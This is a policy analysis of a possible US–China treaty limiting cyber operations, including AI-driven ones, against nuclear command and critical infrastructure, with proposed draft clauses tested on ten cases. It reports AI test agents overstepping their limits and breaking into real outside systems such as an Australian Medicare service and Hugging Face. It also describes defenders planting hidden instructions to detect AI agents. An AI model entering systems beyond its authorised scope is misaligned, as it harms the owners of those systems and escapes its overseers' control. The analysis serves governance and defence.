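*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) sets out how the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software. The software had to be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat protective measures. It also had to extract data, or change the way a program ran so that the program would carry out instructions from outside. The Arrangement controlled the equipment and software used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself.

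The definition describes much of what defenders do. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that it covered protective products that change how other programs run. "Technology" for developing intrusion software could include the proof of concept that a researcher sends to a software maker to explain what needs fixing. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it indicated that showing an exploit to a foreign national might require a licence, so two colleagues in the same office could have needed one to discuss a bug.

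The department received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017, with security researchers on their team. The members made three main changes:

- The control on software now covered tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
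- People could exchange technology for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to incidents without a licence.
- Ordinary software updates were exempt if the system's owner or administrator had authorised them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the new wording into effect in the United States in January 2022. The rule lets companies export these tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use a tool on a system "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator". The same password-testing program can therefore be exempt when a bank orders the test but need a licence when a criminal wants it.

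The 2013 drafters had tried to identify bad software by its behaviour. After years of argument, the American rule depends on whether the people who run the target have agreed, and a treaty could start from that test. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* calls the revised wording broad and potentially harmful to researchers. An export control can work despite some vagueness because officials can settle a doubtful case before anything leaves the country. Nobody could settle such cases under a ban between two rival governments, so its exemptions need to be clearer.

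### Could a ban allow finding flaws but not exploiting them?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. In June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and health-care organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reported that partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

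The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measured this skill, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Claude model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

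The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four others that were not security flaws.

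A rule based on this difference, allowing states to use AI to find flaws but not to write exploits, would hurt defenders badly. Epoch AI thinks the model's reports contain fewer false alarms partly because the model is good at writing exploits and can test its own findings. The rule would also be as hard to enforce as a ban on building disruptive software at home, and newer models may not show the same gap between the two skills.

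Companies can make more use of the difference, because they control who uses their models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that the company has offered security professionals since October 2026. The first covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that flaws are real. Security professionals need the second to develop exploits or break into systems in authorised tests. The third is for high-risk tests of systems such as power grids, and allows each organisation only 25 users. Confirming a flaw may involve checking an exploit, so even a company that can see what its customers do has not fully separated exploit work from the first level.

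For the second level, Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It had reason not to rely on the model to recognise an attack. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of models this capable.

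A Chinese official might not see Project Glasswing as defensive. Its launch partners were American, and Anthropic's announcement said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Anthropic also reviews applications for its highest level of access together with the US government. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview, and an unauthorised group had gained access through a contractor. Both reports are second-hand, but they show why a treaty should not exempt a whole programme or a list of trusted organisations. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, perhaps with the same model, so the exemption has to depend on what the agency is doing in each operation.

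### Two national rules on disclosing flaws

The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it discovers or keep it for its own use. The White House's 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An interagency board decides, and the NSA runs its secretariat, according to the National Law Review. The board also has intermediate options, such as limiting how agencies may use the flaw or telling some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing it.

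Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*. He wrote that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep theirs. He also doubted that American disclosures would fix the specific flaws adversaries were using. The government was under pressure because it had lost control of secret hacking tools that others then used in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). Those attacks are the best argument against keeping flaws secret, since a government cannot be sure that only it will use them.

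China's rule applies to companies, not to flaws the government itself discovers. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. A foreign software maker may therefore have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw before it has a fix.

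Beijing can point out that the rule is partly defensive. It forbids anyone to use flaws for activities that "endanger network security" (The Hacker News, *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government*, 2021). It also restricts publishing flaws before a fix is ready, which many Western researchers would consider good practice. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among China's current rules.

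American critics think the rule supplies Chinese hackers with flaws to exploit. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) says the legislation "weaponizes" the country's security research. There is some evidence for this. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 companies separately supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 flaws a year, and judged that the ministry almost certainly considers them for offensive use. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rule took effect and thought the rule was a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. None of this shows how many of the reported flaws Chinese hackers have used.

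China also has reasons for suspicion, since it says the NSA used a flaw in a foreign messaging service to attack China's National Time Service Center. An American board that has the NSA as its secretariat and can choose not to disclose flaws in products sold in China is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

Neither government will hand over its collection of flaws, and neither could check whether the other had done so. A treaty should therefore leave both national rules in place and state that permission to keep a flaw does not allow its use on a protected system. It should also not copy the Wassenaar exemption for "vulnerability disclosure" word for word. That exemption covers reports to organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", which seems to include the Chinese ministry even if it passes the report to spies. The treaty should exempt someone who reports a flaw, but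 not a recipient who uses the flaw for an attack.

### Consent, location and purpose

A drafter could exempt operations that the system's owner has agreed to, operations that stay on one's own networks, or operations with a defensive purpose. The results differ sharply for a security test, a police clean-up and a raid on an attacker's server.

| Hypothetical case | Consent rule | Location rule | Purpose rule |
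|---|---|---|---|
| A security company breaks into a hospital's network at the hospital's request | Exempt, within the agreed limits | Exempt only if "own networks" includes a client's | Exempt |
| Police remove malware from home routers with a court's approval | Exempt only if the court can stand in for the owners | Exempt only if "own" means anywhere in the country | Exempt |
| A military agency enters an attacker's server abroad | Not exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

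**Consent** suits the commissioned test best, because the hospital knows what it has agreed to and investigators can check the written contract. But the American export rule accepts consent from a system's owner, operator or administrator, so a contractor that manages a hospital's computers could approve an intrusion that the hospital had never heard of. This would be a serious gap in a treaty, because the contractor might be a foreign company acting on its own government's orders. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that Chinese law compels companies to support state security objectives, and American law can also force companies to help the authorities.

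An intelligence service could also obtain real consent by deception, for example by setting up a security company, offering a small waterworks a cheap test and leaving a backdoor. To limit this risk, the organisation that runs the service being tested should have to consent in writing before the test. The consent should name the systems, the permitted effects and the end date, and the tester should have to disclose any government it works for. The exemption should end with the test, so that any access the tester keeps counts as an ordinary violation. If an AI agent strays into a neighbouring network during the test, the operator's consent does not cover that network. Whether the state is responsible for the accident is a separate question.

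A rule based on location is better for research. It lets anyone find flaws and prove them on equipment they control, as Anthropic did on its isolated machines, without explaining their purpose. Both governments could easily accept this rule because they would not have to reveal anything.

However, the term "own networks" would need a careful definition. A government could rent a server in the other country and call it its own, or claim equipment that its state telephone company operates there. The exemption should cover only systems that the actor runs, in territory its government administers, and only while the effects stay there. A military could still practise on copies of foreign equipment, but outsiders could not detect this even if it were prohibited.

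The router case fits neither rule perfectly. Thousands of owners have not consented, and many would never answer a letter asking for consent. A court can reasonably decide for them, but only for devices in its own country. Otherwise each government could ask its own judges to approve intrusions abroad. The court's order should name the malware, allow officers to disable only that, forbid them to read or copy the owners' files, and require them to tell the owners afterwards.

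A treaty between two states could leave such domestic clean-ups alone, because it protects each country's systems from the other. But infected routers are rarely all in one country. If an AI agent follows the malware across a border, it may reach a device that connects a clinic or a waterworks. The agent should stop at any device it can't locate, even if this leaves some malware in place.

An exemption based on purpose would cover all three cases, which makes it attractive to governments but dangerous in a treaty. American forces could claim it for much of their "defend forward" doctrine, and China could describe its access to American water systems as deterrence. Investigators would again have to prove what foreign officers intended. It is safer to use purpose to remove an exemption than to grant one. For example, a tester who has the hospital's consent but plans to sell the passwords should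 lose the exemption.

Even without a purpose exemption, the military agency could enter an ordinary rented server, because a ban limited to NC3 and essential services would not cover such servers. Other laws might still forbid the operation.

The hard case is a hospital's or power company's server, which attackers may have hijacked because others hesitate to touch it. Entering it could disrupt treatment or cut off power, and its owner might see only a foreign military in the network. The agency should have to ask the other government to shut the attacker out, even though that government may be slow to answer or behind the attack.

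For NC3 and operational technology, the treaty should not let the victim act alone if no answer comes within a few hours. Such a deadline would put pressure on a government that preferred to stay silent, but it would also tempt a state to stage an attack on itself from a hijacked power company, wait for the deadline to pass and then enter the company's controls legally. While waiting for an answer, the victim can still block traffic from the server, because it can do that on its own network.

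## Assigning responsibility and checking compliance

A power company that finds an intruder in its control system may know within hours which computer sent the commands. That computer could be a home router hijacked without its owner's knowledge. The intruder may be an intelligence officer, an employee of a company that sells to intelligence services, or a criminal. It may also be an AI agent that left its test environment, with no person directing it. A treaty has to define which of these a state is responsible for, using criteria that a victim can meet with the evidence it has.

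### Whose operations count

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out general rules on when a state is responsible for an act. A state is responsible for what all its organs do, civilian as well as military, even if an official exceeds orders. A ban that bound "each party" would therefore cover China's Ministry of State Security and the CIA, which a ban on "military" operations might not. A state is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

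Responsibility is hardest to assign for contractors. The victims of QTFY, the company group behind the scanning tool QScan, included NASA, the US Senate and the Justice Department, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026). FOX 13 News' *US shuts down China-linked hacking tools accused of targeting NASA, federal agencies* (2026) reported that QTFY sold hacking services and made attacks appear to come from outside China. The FBI said QTFY had also targeted power companies, telecom providers and hospitals for nearly a decade, MeriTalk reported.

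Beijing's Integrity Technology Group is a similar case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes a network of more than 200,000 devices that hackers working for the company had infected. US authorities broke up the network in 2024. In October 2026 they seized seven web domains in another operation against hackers working with the company, according to AsiaOne's *US announces effort to disrupt hacking infrastructure* (2026). The tools involved had been used to scan critical infrastructure and in some cases to hack it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026). Uren expects Beijing to keep using such networks because they are useful.

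The most revealing case is that of i-Soon, a contractor whose internal files leaked in February 2024. A year later the Justice Department charged eight of its employees and two Chinese police officers. Some of the alleged break-ins were commissioned, at $10,000 to $75,000 per e-mail inbox. In others, i-Soon acted on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to state security and police bureaus.

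Most of this evidence comes from the US government, and the Chinese government rejects such accusations, but the i-Soon leak offers some independent support for the general picture. The United States also uses contractors. Edward Snowden was working for one, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he copied NSA files.

Under the general rules, China would be responsible for a break-in that a ministry ordered from i-Soon, because the order is an instruction. It probably would not be responsible for one that i-Soon carried out in the hope of a sale, unless China controlled the company closely enough. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in question. In 1999 the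 war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" of an organised armed group as enough. The International Court rejected that looser test in 2007.

A victim of hacking can almost never prove effective control, because it would need the contractor's messages with the ministry, and only an unusual leak like i-Soon's would provide them.

### "Conduct", "knowingly support" and a duty to stop

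An agreement can assign responsibility more broadly than the general rules do. The 2015 US–China agreement used the words "conduct or knowingly support". A stricter treaty could also require states to stop activity they know is coming from their own territory. The table assumes that the victim can prove the facts in the left-hand column.

| Who enters the power company | "Conduct" | "Knowingly support" | Duty to stop after notice |
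|---|---|---|---|
| A military or intelligence unit | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A contractor, on a ministry's order | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A contractor, hoping to sell the data | No breach | Breach if the ministry keeps buying such data | Breach if the state lets the company continue |
| Criminals whom the police leave alone | No breach | Breach only if "support" includes protection | Breach if the state lets them continue |
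| An AI company's agent that strays during a test | No breach | No breach | Breach if the state does not make the company stop it |
| A foreigner abroad, using an open-weight model developed in the state | No breach | No breach | No breach, unless the attack passes through the state's territory |

"Conduct" is the clearest standard, but it is also the easiest to evade because a government can move the work to a contractor. "Knowingly support" would cover most of that contracted work if the treaty defines both words. Support should include payment, tools, access, protection from arrest and the purchase of stolen material. Knowledge is harder to define because a ministry can buy a stolen file without asking where it came from. The treaty could presume knowledge if the other government has identified the contractor in writing and the ministry keeps buying afterward.

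A duty to stop attacks depends much less on proving a link to the state. The victim has to show that an attack is coming from the other country, but not who ordered it. Both governments have already accepted weak versions of this duty. In 2015 they agreed to cooperate with requests to "mitigate malicious cyber activity emanating from their territory", as far as their laws allowed. Under one of the UN norms of the same year, states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber acts. The UN experts explained in 2021 that this norm does not oblige a state to monitor everything on its networks, and that notifying a state is not in itself an accusation.

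The duty would fall on many innocent states. MeriTalk reports that QTFY sent its traffic through devices in more than 130 countries, so a Chinese attack on a Japanese waterworks might appear to come from a house in Ohio. The United States should therefore have to disconnect the device in Ohio, but the attack should not count as American.

China or the United States could also use such a duty to demand action against dissidents or researchers whom it calls hackers. Limiting the duty to attacks in progress against protected systems would make this harder, as would limiting the required response to stopping the traffic and preserving the records, with no obligation to hand anyone over.

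The three standards work best together. A state would breach the treaty if it conducted or knowingly supported a prohibited operation. It would breach the duty to stop such operations only if it received a specific notice and failed to act in time. For operations using open-weight models, responsibility should depend on the location of the user and the servers, not the developer's nationality. Otherwise, China could be held responsible if a teenager in Brazil used a Chinese model in an attack, and the United States could be held responsible if the model were American.

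### Operations that nobody ordered

An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government system, during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

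In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

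No government ordered any of these intrusions. If one of them had hit the control network of a Chinese power company, the United States would not have "conducted" the intrusion, because a private developer is not a state organ, and would not have knowingly supported it. Its obligations would start when it learned of the intrusion, and the Medicare case suggests that this could take months.

If an AI agent belongs to Cyber Command or the Chinese armed forces, the state should be responsible for what it does. A state is already responsible when an officer exceeds orders, and it would be strange to excuse it because software did the same. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, asks what should happen when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, and argues that talks could help the two powers tell accidents from intended uses.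 They could, but that distinction would give every government caught intruding in a power grid a reason to blame its agent. The treaty should therefore treat the act as the state's own, and an accident should affect only the consequences the state faces. An access ban should excuse a mistake if the state had set written limits for the agent, withdrew it at once and reported the entry before the victim complained. If the agent blacked out a city, the state should also owe compensation.

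Nuclear safety offers a model for the notice. In April 1986 Swedish technicians detected radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow had announced the accident. Five months later governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may spread significant radiation across borders. The duty applies regardless of fault, so a government can report an accident without admitting blame.

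A similar rule for stray agents could require:

- **From the developer to its government:** a report within 24 hours of discovering that an agent has entered a protected system abroad.
- **From that government to the other:** a notice within 24 hours of the report, or immediately if the agent is still active.
- **In the notice:** the organisation and system affected, the times, whether the agent has stopped, and any accounts, files or changed settings it left behind.

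A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Governments would also have to require developers to review the records of any test that could reach the internet, perhaps within a week. Otherwise, the victim of an event like the Medicare breach could still go three months without being told, even if everyone met their deadlines.

The hardest notice to give would be that a military can no longer stop one of its own AI agents. Dubber and Lazar point out that software needs no fuel or ammunition, so losing control of it is unlike losing control of a drone. The victim would need to know how to recognise the agent, but sharing that knowledge would make the tool useless, so the military might keep quiet. The treaty could require it to share a detection signature, a pattern that defenders can search for, without sharing the code. The military would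 still lose the tool, which is a good reason not to deploy an agent without a reliable way to halt it.

### Why cyber bans resist inspection

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. An inspector can count missile silos without making the missiles useless. But if China showed inspectors how it gets into American water companies' networks, the companies would quickly block that access, and if it revealed its exploits, software makers would fix the flaws.

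Copying makes compliance harder to check, because a state could delete its tools in front of an inspector and keep a copy on a portable drive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits are hardest to monitor when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and both are widely used. Software for breaking into networks is close to the worst case, since security testers use the same tools on the same computers.

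States can also easily deny intrusions. Bloomberg Government reported that an allied advisory in April 2026 described networks of hijacked devices as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect across the internet. By contrast, other countries can see where a missile came from when a state tests one.

The best reply is that these objections apply mainly to bans on having cyber weapons. If a ban instead covers entering certain systems, the owners of those systems can check them for intrusions. China would not have to open its military networks to show that it had not broken into an American power company. The Americans would search the company's computers, which they already have good reason to do.

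The problem then becomes detection. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, argued that verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A blackout is easy to detect, though the victim still has to find the cause. Hidden access fails Nitze's test because it can go unnoticed for years, as Volt Typhoon's did, and access to a few important substations could matter a great deal in a war.

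Widespread access is easier to detect than a single intrusion. Suppose each hidden intrusion has a 5 percent chance of discovery in a given year, independently of the others. A state with access to one utility will probably escape notice that year. If it has access to thirty, the chance that someone finds at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Real discoveries are not independent, because defenders who find one intrusion learn what to look for elsewhere. This makes a large campaign even riskier after the first discovery. But AI agents could learn to hide better, which would lower the 5 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a ban on entry could limit large pre-positioning campaigns while missing a few well-chosen intrusions.

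Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Compliance with a cyber ban would be somewhat easier to check, because hidden access has to be on the victim's computers, where the victim can look for it, while a germ weapon can stay hidden in its owner's laboratory. Even so, neither government is likely to trust the ban enough to disarm.

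### What outsiders can check

Four kinds of evidence are available without the accused state's cooperation or with very little of it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic traces | Which accounts, tools and computers the intruder used | Intruders plant false clues or use the victim's own software |
| Patterns over time | Which group is responsible, and whom it probably serves | The pattern may take years to emerge, and groups share tools |
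| Victims' reports | That a system failed or that someone entered it | Accidents look like attacks, and some victims stay silent |
| Declared national rules | What a state's officers may and may not do | Officers may ignore the rules |

Forensic traces show what happened more reliably than they show who did it. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged this evidence, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A government that had retaliated in the first week might have targeted the wrong country.

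Patterns over time are harder to fake. In 2014 FireEye found that 89 percent of one group's malware samples had been built between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Moscow's time zone. One such clue proves little, but investigators can combine it with years of evidence about the group's targets, tools and mistakes. AI agents will weaken this method because they can work at any hour and write new tools for each victim. The choice of victims may then become the most useful pattern, because it still reflects what the attacker wants.

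Victims often misunderstand what has happened to them. In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that hackers in Russia had destroyed a pump at a small water company near Springfield. Federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. A company contractor had logged in while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Other victims know what happened but don't report it, because they fear for their share price. A treaty can't work without rules that make operators report incidents. Since November 2025 China has required critical infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within an hour, whereas the 2022 American law on incident reporting allows 72 hours.

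Each government could easily publish an order that forbids its agencies to enter the protected systems and requires human-set limits for AI agents in other operations. This would fill a gap, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons expressly excludes cyber operations. A published order cannot prove compliance, but it gives government lawyers grounds to object to a planned violation and makes a leak about one more damaging. In the United States, Congress must receive notice of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, and the press publishes leaks. China has no comparable outside check on its armed forces, so Washington would be right to give a Chinese order less weight as evidence than Beijing could give an American one.

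### Showing that AI chose a step

Evidence on the victim's computers can suggest that an AI model sent the commands. An agent may work on many machines at once, answer error messages within a second or two, or try passwords it has invented. Defenders can also plant hidden instructions that a person would ignore but a language model might follow. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, did this on a decoy server and also measured how fast each visitor replied. Among more than eight million attempted attacks, it found eight possible AI agents.

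None of this evidence shows whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. If an officer tells an agent to open a particular circuit breaker, the victim sees activity at machine speed, although a person chose the effect. If the agent picks the breaker and an officer types the command, the activity leaves traces of a human operator.

The attacker holds the evidence that would settle whether a person ordered the step or the model chose it: the original order, the harness settings, the approval records and the model's reasoning before the step. With this evidence, investigators could run the same model on the same order and see how often it made the same choice. AISI replayed its July 2026 incident this way, but it had run the test itself and had the records. A hostile government will not hand them over, and a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

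States could agree that each agency would keep a log of its agents' orders and approvals and send the other side a daily cryptographic hash of it, without revealing the contents. After a serious incident, the agency could disclose the relevant part of the log, and the hash would prove that nobody had rewritten it since. This would help a state prove its innocence or show that the incident was an accident. It would not stop an agency from running a second set of agents without logging them.

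A rule that applies only when AI chose the target or effect is nearly impossible to check from outside. This is another reason to prohibit operations against the protected systems, whatever the means. In permitted operations, human control of agents would have to depend mostly on declared rules and each state's self-discipline.

### One incident, from detection to the call

Suppose that at 02:10 one morning, when it is early afternoon in Washington, breakers open at several substations in eastern China and 60,000 customers lose power. Staff restore it by hand within an hour.

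When a system fails, its operators first have to find out whether anyone attacked it. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) counts at least eight American systems that failed between 12 and 17 November, from causes that included an old software bug at Microsoft and ageing aviation equipment. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that US officials found no evidence that the failures were connected or that malicious actors were involved. If governments had to contact each other about every failure, the United States would have called Beijing repeatedly that week.

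In this case the records rule out a fault. The commands came through the account of an engineer who was asleep at home. Minutes earlier, dozens of passwords that the company had never used were tried from the same account. The connection came from a rented server in Virginia. Those responsible may be an American agency, an American developer that has lost track of a test agent, or a criminal anywhere in the world who chose the server for its low price.

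China should call before it has a firm attribution, because that could take weeks and its military will be drawing its own conclusions in the meantime.

| By when | China, whose grid failed | The United States, where the server is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours after detection | Gives the time, the region and the server's address. Asks Washington to stop the traffic and preserve the records | Confirms within an hour that a named officer has the request |
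| 12 hours after the call | Says whether the intrusion is continuing | Says whether the traffic has stopped and whether any American developer has reported a stray agent |
| 72 hours after the call | Shares samples of the commands | Says what it has learned about who used the server, and whether it answers for them |
| 30 days after the call | Gives its conclusion about the cause | Gives a written account and says what it has done to prevent a repeat |

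China could withhold its network maps, the equipment involved and how it detected the intruder. The United States could withhold intelligence sources, a developer's trade secrets and personal details protected by law. Neither should be able to withhold that an attack is still going on. American officials might hesitate to describe the flaw the intruder used, because a Chinese ministry could pass the description to spies. They could instead tell the software's maker about the flaw and give the power company a way to block its use until a repair is ready.

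If a test agent was responsible, the call could work very well. The developer would confirm it had stopped the agent and list everything the agent had changed, so the Chinese engineers could clean up in a day. If a stranger had rented the server, Washington could have it switched off quickly, but identifying the customer might need a court order and help from a third country.

If an American agency had carried out the attack, Washington would be tempted to lie. The treaty could allow it to reply that "the activity has stopped and will not resume", without admitting responsibility. The violator would avoid a confession, but on the first night stopping the attack matters more to China than an apology. The reply would not excuse the breach, and China could pursue it later with whatever evidence it had. A state that gave this reply three times in a year would also give the other side good reason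 to suspect it of repeated violations.

None of these arrangements is publicly known to be in place. EconoTimes reports that the two governments have not said who would staff the incident channel or what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for giving notice, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The officer on duty would need to be able to reach power regulators, AI developers and the military at any hour. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called for secure channels between infrastructure operators and governments. A stray-agent notice would depend on similar channels.

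A treaty should also specify what happens if a state does not reply. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. If the first deadline passes without a reply, the victim could take the matter to the military crisis line and then to the leaders, and could publish its evidence. The lack of a reply should still not give the victim a right to enter the other country's protected systems.

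## Three draft clauses tested on ten cases

A drafter can choose the systems, acts and actors carefully and still write a bad clause, because the choices affect one another when combined. Testing the wording on invented cases is an easy way to find the faults. The three clauses below are illustrations for this purpose, and no government has proposed any of them.

The narrow clause protects only NC3:

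> Neither party shall disrupt the other party's nuclear command, control and communications through computer networks, by any means, or knowingly support anyone who does.

Richard Danzig of the think tank CNAS made a similar proposal in 2014. According to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018), he wanted the United States, China and Russia to commit firmly to not attacking one another's nuclear command systems. He feared that cyber meddling could weaken deterrence between Washington and Moscow.

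The middle clause adds a ban on entry and a rule about AI agents:

> Neither party shall conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that disrupts the other party's nuclear command, control and communications, or that enters those systems or the operational technology of infrastructure listed in the annex. Neither party shall release an AI agent where it could reach any of these systems unless a human has approved the agent's target and effect.

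AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes related ideas that two members of a US–China expert dialogue published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and health care. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Sisson's rule would still let a person order the attack, whereas the middle clause forbids the entry no matter who orders it.

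The broad clause covers the most activity, but only if AI plays a part:

> Neither party shall conduct or knowingly support any AI-enabled cyber activity against critical infrastructure.

The broad clause covers targets similar to those in the peacetime promise that the United States and China discussed in 2015, which could have included power stations, banks, mobile phone networks and hospitals. That promise concerned only crippling attacks. Roll Call's *U.S., China Negotiating Cyber Arms Agreement* (2015) quotes the *New York Times* as saying that it would not have prevented most of what Washington blamed on China, including the theft of millions of government employees' personal data. The broad clause would forbid such theft from critical infrastructure if it were carried out with the help of AI.

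### Results for the ten cases

The scoring assumes that the two countries are at peace and agree on the facts, which favors all three clauses. The annex lists power, water and hospitals. In cases where a government uses an AI agent, an officer has approved a target and an effect. "Allowed" means that neither government breaks the clause, though the act may still be a crime.

| Case | Harmful? | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
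|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government's AI scans a grid's internet-facing devices without entering them | No | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A government's AI agent copies a power company's office e-mail | No | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| An officer plants hidden access in grid controls, using code that an AI model wrote | Yes | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| An AI agent that entered grid controls before the treaty took effect still holds dormant access | Yes | Allowed | Unclear | Banned |
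| An agent aimed at air defences spreads to an early-warning link, and the link's operators switch it off for an hour to remove the agent | Yes | Unclear | Banned | Unclear |
| A government laboratory's AI finds a flaw in grid equipment, and the laboratory tells the maker | No | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| An intelligence agency finds the same flaw with AI and keeps it secret | No | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
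| Criminals with an open-weight model black out a city | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A company's test agent strays into a water plant's controls | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A government's AI agent removes malware from home routers in the other country | No | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |

| Clause | Unclear cases | Harmful acts missed | Harmless acts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
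| Narrow | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Broad | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The narrow clause is the clearest, but it misses more harmful acts than the other two. The broad and middle clauses miss the same two harmful acts, but the broad one would make both governments give up far more.

### The judgments of harm

An act counts as harmful here if it disrupts nuclear command or an essential service, or if it gives an outsider access to controls that could be used to do so. The blackout and the lost hour of early warning meet the first condition. The planted access, the dormant agent and the stray test agent meet the second, even though they haven't disrupted anything yet.

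The other five judgments are easier to dispute. Scanning is so common that power companies could hardly treat each scan as an injury, but industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt them. A scan that crashed a pump would move into the harmful group. Removing malware helps the routers' owners, though they might object to a foreign government doing it. Telling the maker about a flaw is the least doubtful of the five, because the maker can then repair it.

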